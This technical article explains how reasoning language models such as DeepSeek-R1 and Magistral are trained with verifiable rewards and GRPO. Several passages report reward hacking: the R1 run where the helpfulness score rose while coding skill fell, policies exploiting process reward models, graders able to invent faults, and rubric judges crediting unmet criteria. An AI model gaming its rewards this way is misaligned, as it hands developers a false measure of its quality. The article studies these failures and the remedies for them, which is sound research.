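A reward for correct answers does not depend on whether people can read the reasoning. R1-Zero mixed languages within a single chain of thought, and DeepSeek's researchers think this may be because the base model's training data was mostly Chinese and English. Mistral's early experiments produced text that made sense but mixed English, Chinese and Russian words, which users would not have wanted.

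When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

This share falls a little with every foreign word, while Mistral's bonus is all or nothing. Mistral strips out formulas and code, uses a classifier to identify the language of the problem, the reasoning and the answer, and gives 0.1 if all three match. A few stray foreign words may well not change the classifier's result. To apply the bonus to languages other than English, Mistral translated a tenth of its English problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian. The model then learned to reason in other languages too.

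DeepSeek tested how its language reward affected performance by training a model with 7 billion weights both with and without it. The reward kept language consistency stable during training, while the model trained without it mixed languages more and more. The two models scored about the same on AIME, but the one trained with the reward did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read.

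Mistral reports that its bonus did not harm performance on reasoning tasks, though Magistral Medium scored 4.3 to 9.9 points lower on translated versions of AIME 2024 than on the English original. Mistral suggests that having to reason in the user's language may be part of the cause. But the model it started from also scored lower on the translated versions, by about as much, so the bonus is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

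### Rewards that failed

A reward for the final answer gives the model very little information, because a response of 10,000 tokens receives a single number that does not show where the reasoning went wrong. DeepSeek and Mistral both tried to give more detailed feedback but abandoned it.

DeepSeek tried a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the result, and ran into three problems. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, because models were not reliable enough at labelling steps and people were too slow. Finally, the policy learned to exploit the process reward model, as it does with other neural graders. DeepSeek found such models useful for picking the best of several finished responses, but not worth the extra computation in training.

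DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which had worked for the Go program AlphaGo. The search builds a solution piece by piece, while a second network, the value model, estimates how promising each partial solution is. DeepSeek used the search to find solutions, trained both the policy and the value model on them, and repeated the process. But text can continue in vastly more ways than a board game, and Yao and colleagues' search only had to cover the three steps of the Game of 24. When DeepSeek limited the number of continuations, the search tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model guided every step, and DeepSeek could not train one accurate enough for the cycle to keep improving the policy. DeepSeek's researchers add that their failures don't show that either method is incapable of producing a good reasoning model.

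Mistral's verifier gives a program no credit for correctness unless it passes every test, so on hard problems all the rollouts often fail and Mistral has to discard them. In a 250-step trial with a 24-billion-weight model, Mistral instead rewarded the fraction of tests passed, which cut the discarded data by about two thirds. But the model scored 2 points lower on LiveCodeBench, and its responses lengthened more slowly.

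Mistral's explanation is that partial credit can reward wrong solutions. For example, if a problem asks whether a number is prime and half the tests use composite numbers, a program that always prints "no" gets half the credit. A loss of 2 points in a short trial is weak evidence against partial credit in general, but it was enough for Mistral to keep the stricter rule.

The clearest failure came from general requests, such as creative writing and role-playing. DeepSeek had no rules for scoring these, so it used learned reward models after all. To train the helpfulness model, it had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of responses four times, in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It also made sure that the winning and losing responses were similar in length overall, so that the reward model would not learn to prefer long ones.

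These precautions were not enough. In one run of about 700 steps, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces problems fell. This is reward hacking, in which the model earns more reward while getting worse at what the reward was supposed to measure. To limit this, DeepSeek used the preference rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps in the last stage of R1's training.

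### Scoring proofs

By late 2025, DeepSeek was using a neural grader for mathematics after all, because there was no other way to reward proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. By contrast, a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to grade prose proofs and another to write them.

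They collected 17,503 competition proof problems, generated proofs with an existing model and had mathematicians score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. They then used reinforcement learning to train a grader to list a proof's faults and then score it. The grader's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the mathematicians' score and s′ was its own, provided that it used the required format.

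A grader could still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the faults it listed. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a third model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults were real and justified the score, and multiplied the grader's reward by the result. The meta-verifier's average quality rating for the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores stayed as accurate as before.

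The model that writes proofs must also assess its own work. Its reward, if the format is right, is

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}}$$

The first term is the grader's score for the proof. The second is the accuracy of the model's own score (again 1 minus the difference from the grader's) multiplied by the quality of its self-assessment. Suppose this quality is perfect. A proof that deserves 0 earns 0.24 if the model scores it 0, and nothing if the model scores it 1. A proof that deserves 0.5 earns 0.62 if the model scores it accurately and 0.50 if the model scores it 1. A complete proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. The model therefore earns the most by finding and fixing its mistakes before it finishes.

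Shao and colleagues kept retraining the grader on new proofs as the proof writer improved, because a fixed grader would eventually have become exploitable. DeepSeek had originally objected to neural reward models for the same reason. To label the new proofs, they ran the grader on each one many times and had the meta-verifier check any faults it reported. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

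The resulting model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the trained grader. The model used a very large amount of computation to produce them. For each problem, it began with 64 proofs, graded each of them 64 times and refined the best ones for up to 16 rounds.

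### Scoring open-ended answers

For questions in medicine, writing or everyday advice, the most common approach in 2025 and 2026 has been the rubric, a checklist written for one particular question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per question on the basis of a reference answer. Another model, the judge, decides which criteria a response meets. If criterion j has weight w<sub>j</sub>, and c<sub>j</sub> is 1 when the response meets it and 0 when it does not, the reward is

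$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose a medical question has an essential criterion with weight 1.0, an important one with weight 0.7 and an optional one with weight 0.3. A response that meets the first two scores 1.7 out of 2.0, or 0.85. If the checklist's only item is a match with the reference answer, the formula becomes the ordinary RLVR reward.

Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the judge read the checklist and gave a single mark from 1 to 10, instead of adding up weights. They tested models on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, which has checklists written by doctors. A model trained on the judge's marks alone scored 23.9%. The score rose to 31.7% when the judge also had a reference answer during training, and to 35.9% when it had a checklist based on one. But GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, both supplied the training rewards and marked the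 test, so part of the gain may come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini marks highly. Training with checklists also improved scores on GPQA Diamond by about 7% in relative terms over training on marks without a checklist. This is safer evidence because that test is multiple choice.

A later study by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the worry is justified. They trained models on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the judge. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of criteria newly credited by the judge that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake.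 They gave credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion, implied a claim without stating it, or merely covered the right general topic.

A stronger judge can't make up for a flawed checklist. When panel members compared responses using the checklist, they preferred the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of medical questions. Without the checklist, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this reversal to the checklists' contents. About 90% of the weight went to things a response should include, and less than 9% to checking facts or avoiding faults. Training made responses longer and more complete, but also less accurate and much less concise. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers ran each setting only once and did not test whether changing the checklists would solve the problem.

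Other researchers have since proposed remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the policy does not always train on the same checklist. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a checklist before training begins. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, also cites work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open questions gave better results than using either alone.

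DeepSeek and Mistral both moved to this kind of mixture. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes rule-based rewards for reasoning, with a length penalty and a language reward, and a separate rubric for each general prompt. An experimental version also used the proof rewards from DeepSeekMath-V2. Mistral trained Ministral 3, a later model, first on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, and then on general requests, where the reward was the fraction of criteria met. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that the second stage improved chat and instruction following and did not lower science and mathematics scores, which sometimes rose.

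## How GRPO turns scores into training

A verifier gives each response a single score, but training has to raise or lower the probability of every token in it. R1 and Magistral both do this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) for a mathematics model with 7 billion weights, almost a year before R1. Mistral changed five parts of it for Magistral, drawing mainly on fixes other researchers published in March 2025.

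### Comparing answers to the same question

A correct answer to an easy problem says little about how good the response was, because most attempts would have succeeded. GRPO therefore compares each response with others to the same question. The model samples a group of G responses, the verifier scores them, and a program computes the advantage of response i from its reward r<sub>i</sub>:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

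Suppose the model writes eight responses and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures the spread around the mean, is 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so an update pushes up the probability of the tokens in the two correct responses and pushes down the probability of those in the other six.

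| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

Rare outcomes get the largest advantages, whether they are successes or failures. When all eight rewards are equal, no response differs from the mean, so the model learns nothing from the group. (The formula then divides zero by zero, which programs avoid by adding a tiny constant to the standard deviation.)

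GRPO trains the model against wrong solutions, which STaR, the 2022 method, discarded. *DeepSeekMath* compared GRPO with a method that samples responses from the current model and trains only on the correct ones, weighting them equally. GRPO did better on two benchmarks with a 1.3-billion-weight model. But GRPO also used graded scores from a learned reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from penalizing wrong answers.

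### The objective, part by part

Let q be the question, o<sub>i</sub> the i-th response and |o<sub>i</sub>| its length in tokens. For the t-th token of that response, the probability ratio ρ compares the token's probability under the current weights with its probability under the weights that generated it:

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{p_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}{p_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

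For each token, GRPO takes the smaller of two values:

$$S_{i,t} = \min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big]$$

It then changes the weights so as to increase the average of these values, minus a penalty:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\frac{S_{i,t} - \beta D_{i,t}}{G\,|o_i|}\right]$$

Developers often make several updates from one batch of responses. After the first update, the weights differ from those that generated the responses, and the ratio ρ corrects for the difference. Before the first update, ρ is 1 for every token, and each token contributes A<sub>i</sub>∇<sub>θ</sub> log p<sub>θ</sub> to the gradient. This has the same form as the gradient that STaR approximates, with the advantage in place of the reward.

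Clipping limits how much the model can gain from one batch by changing a token's probability. The clip function returns ρ if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise returns the nearer limit. With the usual setting of ε = 0.2, the objective stops rising once ρ rises to 1.2 if the advantage is positive, or falls to 0.8 if it is negative. Because the objective takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, the limit applies only to changes that raise the objective. If a token from a wrong response has become 50% more probable, perhaps as a side effect of other changes, training still pushes its probability back down.

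The last term, the KL penalty, discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference policy, which is a frozen copy of the model. KL divergence is a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. DeepSeek estimates it for each token as

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p_\theta} - \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p_\theta} - 1$$

where both probabilities are for the token that the model actually wrote. The estimate is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise. For a token with a probability of 0.5 under the reference and 0.25 under the current policy, it is 2 − 0.69 − 1 = 0.31. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

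*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses, a β of 0.04 and a maximum response length of 1,024 tokens. DeepSeek made only one update per batch there, so ρ was always 1 and the clip had no effect. The clip matters when developers reuse a batch or when the responses come from slightly older weights, as they did in Mistral's training.

### PPO and its second model

GRPO takes its ratio and clip from proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm from 2017 that became standard in training on human preferences. PPO computes the advantage differently. It trains a second network, a value model like the one in DeepSeek's tree search, to predict the final reward from a partial response. Let V(s<sub>t</sub>) be that prediction just before token t, and r<sub>t</sub> the reward for the token, which is zero until the end if only the final answer counts. The usual formula for the advantage is

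$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The settings γ and λ lie between 0 and 1 and control how much weight later events get. If the predicted reward drops from 0.6 to 0.3 after a token, the drop lowers that token's advantage. PPO can therefore distinguish a good step from a bad one within a response, which GRPO can't do because it gives every token the same advantage.

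A value model only helps if its predictions are good. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* argues that good predictions are hard to make for long chains of thought, because the policy may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. The value model is also usually about as large as the policy, so it requires much more memory and computation.

DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on MATH problems, using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a model with 16 billion weights. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source code, but almost as well with λ at 1.0. DeepSeek concluded that GRPO was more practical for large models because PPO needed tuning as well as the extra network.

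In the formula, λ controls how much the final reward counts toward the advantages of early tokens, which is probably why it matters so much. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.006, in the advantage of a token 100 places earlier, so the advantages of early tokens depend almost entirely on the value model's predictions. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel out and the advantage is the final reward minus V(s<sub>t</sub>). GRPO also subtracts an estimate of the expected reward, but gets it by averaging the group's rewards. Tuned PPO and GRPO are therefore quite similar, which would explain their similar results.

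PPO and GRPO also apply the KL penalty in different places. PPO usually subtracts it from the reward at every token, so the total penalty grows with the response's length and may discourage long reasoning. GRPO puts the penalty directly in the objective, separate from the advantage.

GRPO doesn't need a value model, but it needs several responses to each question to compute advantages. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) tested groups of 16 to 256 on a model with 7 billion weights and found that larger groups became more worthwhile as the total number of rollouts grew, especially on hard problems. Large groups seem to be useful for other reasons too, since the pattern was broadly the same with PPO, which doesn't need a group to compute advantages.

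### Magistral's five changes

Mistral's version of the objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i}|o_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i^{\text{norm}},\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i^{\text{norm}}\big]\right]$$

computed only for groups in which at least two rewards differ. *Magistral* credits much of this to two earlier papers. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, presented a version of GRPO developed at ByteDance and Tsinghua University. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed another called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right".

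| Part | Original GRPO | Magistral | Fault that the change addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Included | Removed | Extra computation for little benefit |
| Length | Each response's loss divided by its own length | Group's loss divided by its total length | Weak penalties for long wrong answers |
| Advantages | Divided by the group's standard deviation | Normalized over the minibatch | Extra weight on very easy and very hard problems |
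| Upper clip | Same as the lower clip | Raised to between 0.26 and 0.28 | Slow gains for unlikely tokens |
| Groups with equal rewards | Kept | Removed | Smaller and noisier updates |

### Length

The original formula averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over the group. Suppose two wrong responses each have an advantage of −0.58, but one has 1,000 tokens and the other 10,000. Each token then carries −0.00058 in the short response and only a tenth of that, −0.000058, in the long one. The same division gives the tokens of a short correct response more weight than those of a long one. Liu and colleagues argue that this trains the policy to write shorter responses when it is right and longer ones when it is wrong.

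Mistral and Yu et al. add up the losses of all the tokens in a group and divide by the number of tokens, so every token in the group has equal weight. But a token in a group of long responses counts for less than one in a group of short responses. Dr. GRPO avoids this by dividing by a constant, such as the maximum response length, which gives tokens equal weight across groups as well.

To test Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on MATH questions. With ordinary GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this and made wrong answers on the benchmarks much shorter, and accuracy stayed about the same. The result casts doubt on the common view that growing response length shows improving reasoning, since part of the growth may come from the loss formula.

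It is unclear how far this applies to R1-Zero, because the formula in *DeepSeekMath* divides by response length but the shorter version in the supplement to DeepSeek's Nature paper does not. Code also doesn't always match the formula it implements. Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they examined divided by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every text has the same length and the division does no harm.

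Later work at a much larger scale seems to have reached the opposite conclusion. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained a trillion-weight model by reinforcement learning from its base model. In the first stage, they added up token losses without dividing by response length, to encourage longer reasoning, but the responses became excessively long and repetitive. After retraining the base model on shortened solutions, they went back to dividing by each response's length because they expected the responses to keep growing otherwise.

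These findings may be compatible. Dividing by length weakens both the penalty on long wrong answers and the encouragement for long correct ones. Which effect matters more probably depends on whether long responses tend to be right. Tang and colleagues allowed responses of up to 64,000 tokens, which left much more room for long correct solutions. They also changed several things between stages, so their results don't isolate the effect of the division.

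### Easy and hard problems

Dividing by the group's standard deviation increases the weight of problems that the model almost always or almost never solves, because their rewards vary little. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes this bias as giving such problems larger advantages than evenly split ones. That is true of the rare correct or incorrect response, but the total across the group is still smaller. If one of eight responses is correct, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 5.3, compared with 8 if four are correct. Without the division, the totals are 1.75 and 4. The division therefore raises the harder problem's weight from 44% to 66% of the evenly split problem's weight.

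A simulation in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) suggests that the overall difference between GRPO and Dr. GRPO is modest. It represents each of 6,000 problems by a single adjustable probability of success, with starting difficulties taken from a real dataset. Problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time accounted for 17.0% of the total gradient under GRPO, compared with 14.3% under Dr. GRPO. The extra weight also made GRPO relatively faster on the hardest problems, which a developer might want. The simulation leaves out how learning one problem affects the others in a real language model.

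Mistral subtracts the group's mean from each reward but then normalizes the advantages over the minibatch, the set of responses used for one update:

$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G), \qquad A_i^{\text{norm}} = \frac{A_i - A^{\text{mean}}}{A^{\text{std}}}$$

Here A<sup>mean</sup> and A<sup>std</sup> are the mean and standard deviation of the advantages in the minibatch. Mistral compared this minibatch normalization with normalizing over the group and with no normalization, and found no significant difference in benchmark scores or in the growth of response length. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared the same options in a much larger study with an 8-billion-weight model. It also found similar performance, with a marginal advantage for normalizing over the batch.

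Magistral's small bonuses provide another argument for minibatch normalization, though Mistral doesn't make it. Suppose all eight responses to a problem are wrong, and one also loses the 0.1 bonus for keeping to one language. Seven responses get a reward of 0.2 and one gets 0.1. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives that one response an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it were the only wrong answer out of eight. Under Mistral's rule, its advantage before minibatch normalization is −0.09, compared with about −0.79 for the only wrong answer in a group with no other differences.

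### Entropy collapse

Training on successes can make a policy too predictable. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_\theta(v)\log p_\theta(v)$$

where the sum runs over all the tokens v that could come next. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39. If one of them has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. When Yu and colleagues trained with ordinary GRPO, entropy fell quickly and the responses in some groups became almost identical. The model then had little chance of finding a better approach, since reinforcement learning can only reward what the policy actually tries.

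Yu and colleagues trace part of this collapse to the upper clip. At ε = 0.2, the clip removes any incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 to above 0.012 during the updates from one batch. A token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, but probabilities can't exceed 1, so the upper clip doesn't restrict it. In their training, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

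Yu and colleagues' fix, Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit to 0.28, so the rare token's probability can rise from 0.01 to 0.0128 in one batch. If it rose by the full amount each time, it would pass 0.5 after 16 batches, compared with 22 at the old limit. They kept the lower limit at 0.2 because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens almost to zero.

To keep entropy stable while training Magistral Medium, Mistral adjusted the upper clip limit between 0.26 and 0.28. It also tried an entropy bonus, a term in the objective that increases with entropy. Entropy fell despite the bonus when a 3-billion-weight model was trained on mathematics, but rose far too much with the same coefficient on a mixture of mathematics and code. Raising the clip limit worked better in both cases, maintaining entropy on mathematics and letting it decline on the mixture.

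*Magistral* reports that telling the model to "Be as casual and as long as you want" in the training prompt increased entropy and improved exploration.

### Groups with equal rewards

As a model improves, it gets more problems right every time. These groups have no effect on the update, so the useful part of each batch shrinks and the updates become noisier. If the model has a probability p of solving a problem, the chance that all G responses get the same reward is

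$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance that every answer in a group is wrong is 66% with a group of 8, 44% with a group of 16 and about 4% with a group of 64. This may be one reason larger groups help on hard problems.

Mistral leaves out groups in which every response got the same reward when it forms a batch. Yu and colleagues use a version called dynamic sampling, in which they keep generating responses until the batch has enough groups with differing rewards. This takes more sampling, but generation time usually depends on a few very long responses anyway, and the model needs fewer updates to reach the same accuracy.

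Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain in their main experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and added one technique at a time:

| Method | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + Clip-Higher | 38 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 |
| + equal weight for tokens | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

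DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same base model, and Yu and colleagues passed that in half as many training steps. The first improvement came from no longer penalizing every response that reached the length limit, since some of those contained sound reasoning. Mistral later adopted a weaker form of the gradual length penalty. Each gain depends on the techniques already in place, so the table doesn't show what each technique would contribute alone. The extra weight for long responses added just one point, but they kept it because it made training more stable.

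### Whether to keep the KL penalty

The KL penalty was more useful when the reward came from a model of human preferences. Such a model is reliable only for responses like those it was trained on, so it helps to keep the policy close to its starting point. A verifier can check the answer even when the response is unusual. Mistral also found that the policy moved far from its starting point even with the penalty, which mainly hindered training. Removing the penalty saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model.

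DeepSeek kept the penalty for R1 but periodically replaced the reference with the latest policy, so that the model could change a lot over thousands of steps. Tang and colleagues did the same every 400 steps, with a coefficient of 0.0001, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. In their test with a 104-billion-weight model, training remained stable with the penalty, but without it entropy collapsed and the reward eventually crashed.

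Mistral may still have been right to remove the penalty. Tang and colleagues started from a base model and used an algorithm that amplifies unlikely tokens more strongly, whereas Magistral Medium started from a model that could already follow instructions. Tang's team also dropped the penalty in later stages, after retraining the base model on its own best solutions. A small penalty seems most useful when a run is otherwise unstable.

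### Alternatives to GRPO's clip

Several algorithms since DAPO have changed the ratio or the clip. One problem is that ρ can vary widely from token to token, especially in mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, which use only part of their weights for each token. According to *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), GSPO (group sequence policy optimization) reduces this variation by computing and clipping one ratio for the whole response instead of one per token. SAPO, from Alibaba's Qwen team, replaces the abrupt clip with a gradual one and treats positive and negative advantages differently.

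CISPO, which the Chinese company MiniMax introduced in 2025, deals with what happens to a token beyond the limit. In GRPO, a clipped token stops contributing to the gradient. CISPO limits the token's weight but lets it keep contributing:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\text{sg}\big(\min(\rho_{i,t},\,\varepsilon_{\max})\big)\,A_i\,\log p_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})\right]$$

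T is the total number of tokens, and sg ("stop gradient") means the calculation treats the weight as a fixed number. If the probability of a token in a correct response has risen from 0.01 to 0.02, ρ is 2. GRPO with ε = 0.2 drops the token from the update, while CISPO with a limit of 5 keeps it with a weight of 2. Rare tokens that prove useful can therefore gain probability faster with CISPO.

Tang and colleagues compared four algorithms on their 104-billion-weight model, using the same data and settings. CISPO improved fastest, followed by DAPO and then GRPO, but the faster algorithms were also more prone to entropy collapse and instability. GSPO kept entropy high but did little to lengthen the responses, so Tang and colleagues considered it a poor choice for training that starts from a base model.

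### Which changes matter in long runs

A change that helps in a short experiment may make no difference later, or even turn out worse. To study this, Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). They fitted a curve to each run's accuracy on mathematics problems held out from the training set:

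$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R<sub>C</sub> is the accuracy after computation C, and R<sub>0</sub> is the accuracy at the start. R<sub>max</sub> is the ceiling that the run approaches, C<sub>mid</sub> is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and B controls how steeply accuracy rises. The curve distinguishes methods that learn faster from methods that reach a higher final accuracy. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the result at 100,000.

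In Khatri and colleagues' first round of tests, which made changes to a simpler starting recipe, CISPO and GSPO both had much higher ceilings than DAPO's loss. Tang and colleagues got a poor result with GSPO. The results may differ because Khatri and colleagues fine-tuned their model before reinforcement learning, so it didn't have to learn long reasoning from scratch.

An equally important change was to use more precise numbers in the model's final layer, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Developers usually generate responses with one program and compute the updates with another, and rounding errors make the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. For an unlikely token, an error of 0.2 in the model's raw output changes ρ by about 22%, enough to exceed the usual clip limit even if both programs use identical weights.

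Tang and colleagues had the same problem, and their standard setup collapsed within about 800 steps. Training became stable when they accounted for the mismatch by computing ρ as the training program's current probability divided by the probability the generating program had originally assigned.

Khatri and colleagues then combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed one choice at a time, running each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions now reached almost the same ceiling, including the one with DAPO's loss, differing mainly in how quickly they got there. Even the more precise final layer made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model, though it still helped a larger one. Several of the changes apparently protect against the same instabilities, so removing one does little harm. CISPO still learned faster than DAPO's loss and was much less sensitive to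 the choice of clip limit.

ScaleRL keeps four of Magistral's five changes in some form. It has no KL penalty, normalizes advantages over the batch, leaves out groups whose answers all get the same reward, and averages the loss over all the tokens in a group. It replaces the fifth change, the raised clip limit, with CISPO. Its ceiling of 0.61 was higher than those of the DeepSeek, DAPO, Magistral and MiniMax recipes in the same setup. That comparison used a model with 8 billion weights and mathematics problems, so it doesn't show how the recipes would rank on models as large as R1 or Magistral Medium.

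Choices outside the loss function can matter more than any of these refinements. Allowing longer responses slowed learning at first but raised the performance that training could eventually reach, as did larger batches. A bigger mixture-of-experts model outperformed the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation.

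## How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek trained both R1-Zero and R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base with GRPO and verifiable rewards. It trained R1-Zero to test what reinforcement learning could do alone. To make R1, which was meant for users, DeepSeek alternated two rounds of supervised fine-tuning with two of reinforcement learning. It used R1-Zero only as a source of solutions for R1 to imitate, and did not reuse R1-Zero's weights.

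### Training straight from the base model

Developers usually fine-tune a base model on example responses before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that step for R1-Zero because its researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. The training template required reasoning followed by an answer but included no advice on how to reason, such as checking the result. Habits like checking therefore had to come from the base model or from the rewards.

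According to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the model wrote 16 responses to each question at a temperature of 1. DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time, split them at random into 16 minibatches and made one update from each. By the last update, the weights had changed 15 times since the model wrote the responses, so GRPO's probability ratio was needed to correct for the difference between the current model and the one that wrote them. The KL coefficient was 0.001, a fortieth of the value in *DeepSeekMath*.

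R1-Zero trained for 10,400 updates, or 1.6 passes through its training questions. At 32 questions per update, the set would have contained about 208,000 questions. DeepSeek lists only about 80,000 reasoning problems for its reinforcement learning, so R1-Zero may have had a larger set than R1.

DeepSeek ran the training on 512 H800s, a type of Nvidia chip, for about 198 hours, or 69 seconds per update. One program generated the responses, another computed the reference model's probabilities and a third updated the weights. DeepSeek cleared each one from the chips' memory when it finished, to make room for the next. The verifiers ran at the same time as these programs, since testing code is slow but doesn't need a model in memory. To shorten the wait for the longest responses, DeepSeek used a feature of V3 that drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them.

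DeepSeek limited responses to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then raised the limit to 65,536. Accuracy and average response length both jumped at that point, so the final score depends partly on a decision the researchers made during the run.

### Longer responses and more second thoughts

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a vote among 16 samples raised it to 86.7%. The average human competitor scored 37.8%. The January 2025 version of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper reported 71.0% instead of 77.9%, and Mistral compares its own results with that lower figure. Both versions of the paper report the same scores for voting, MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek tested a later set of weights or repeated the test on the same ones.

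R1-Zero improved mostly on hard problems. Problems in the MATH collection have difficulty levels from 1 to 5. R1-Zero soon reached 90% to 95% accuracy on levels 1 to 3 and stayed there. Over the training run, its accuracy rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4 and from about 55% to 90% on level 5.

Over the same period, R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. To see what the longer responses contained, DeepSeek asked three experts for words that suggest reflection and merged their lists into one of ten, including "wait", "mistake", "however", "verify" and "check". These words appeared five to seven times as often by the end of training as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000.

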